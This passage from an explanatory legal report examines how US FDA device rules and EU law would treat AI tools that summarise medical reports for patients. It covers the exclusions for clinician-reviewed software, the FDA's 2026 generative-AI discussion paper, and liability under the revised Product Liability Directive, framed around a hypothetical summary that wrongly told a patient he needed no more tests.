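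Under direct release, the patient is the user, so the software fails the third condition. The guidance states that software functions that support or provide recommendations to patients "meet the definition of a device". Under other policies, FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk software, so even a device may reach patients without FDA review.

A vendor could instead rely on a separate exclusion for software that displays results. According to the law as quoted in an older FDA guidance document, the exclusion covers displaying test results and a professional's findings, along with general information about them. It doesn't apply if the maker intends the software to interpret or analyze the results. The table shows how these rules probably apply to the main kinds of software.

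| Software | Likely position under US device rules |
|---|---|
| Drafts that a clinician reviews and approves | Probably not a device |
| Standard definitions displayed with the report | Probably not a device |
| Unreviewed rewording of a radiologist's report | Unclear |
| Unreviewed explanations of what laboratory values mean for a patient | Probably a device, though FDA may not enforce the rules |

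The unclear case depends on the difference between rewording and interpreting. An AI tool can put "mild emphysema" in plainer words without making a new medical judgment, but "You don't need any more tests" is a new and false conclusion. The vendor could argue that it intended the tool only to reword the report and that the false sentence was a malfunction. That argument would be less convincing if the vendor's marketing promised to tell patients what their results mean for them.

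Laboratory summaries are closer to interpretation. The older guidance treats some laboratory software as a device just because it analyzes device data to flag a value as out of range.

### FDA's discussion paper

In August 2026, FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, sets no rules. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper leaves open which generative AI functions count as devices, and formal policy could take months or years. The paper also doesn't change the existing decision-support policy (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

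The paper suggests that the FDA could judge risk by how far the software directs or takes action, and by how serious the consequences are if someone relies on a wrong output. The man's summary is high-risk on both measures because it effectively tells him to do nothing, which lets a cancer grow.

Hall Render explains that FDA thinks an output can direct action without words such as "should", and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. FDA is also considering whether software for patients carries more risk than software for professionals, because patients may be less able to judge whether an output is reliable. If FDA adopted this approach, releasing a summary directly to patients would probably require stronger evidence than releasing the same summary after a clinician signs off on it.

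The FDA also asks how manufacturers, clinicians and hospitals should divide responsibility for monitoring AI after launch, according to Arnold & Porter. The answer could affect the man's case, because whoever must check for missing follow-up scans is likely to be blamed when one goes unnoticed.

Groups representing health care providers want developers to be responsible for generative AI medical devices, and told the FDA that developers are best equipped to evaluate them, as Vaidya reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026). Their argument is reasonable for testing the model, since a small hospital can't match a vendor's data or staff. It is less persuasive for direct release, because the hospital decides whether a clinician reads the summary and may be the first to hear about mistakes. An FDA rule also wouldn't settle who compensates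 a patient harmed by an error, which is mostly a matter for state courts.

### The European Union

In the European Union, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. The Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent of the US exclusion for tools that professionals can check, so a clinician's sign-off wouldn't exempt a summary tool. A vendor could argue that rewording a report isn't a medical purpose, but that is hard to defend once the software advises patients on what to do next.

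Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally belongs in class IIa or higher. An independent body must assess it before the maker can sell it.

The revised Product Liability Directive could make it easier for the man to bring a claim against a vendor than it would be in the United States. It explicitly covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. He would have to prove that the software was defective and the defect injured him, but not that the vendor had been careless. If technical complexity made this proof excessively difficult, a court could presume the defect or the causal link once he had shown that it was likely.

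The vendor couldn't use a contract to exclude its liability to the patient, or pay him less because his doctor had also failed to arrange the scan. A court could still reduce his damages if he had been careless himself, so the vendor could argue that the correct report was in his portal.

Claims about the hospital's care would mostly fall under each country's own law, because the directive covers products, not medical services. But an organization that develops software for its own use can count as a manufacturer. A European hospital that builds a summary tool around an open model such as Llama might therefore be liable for a missing follow-up scan both as the man's hospital and as the maker of the software.
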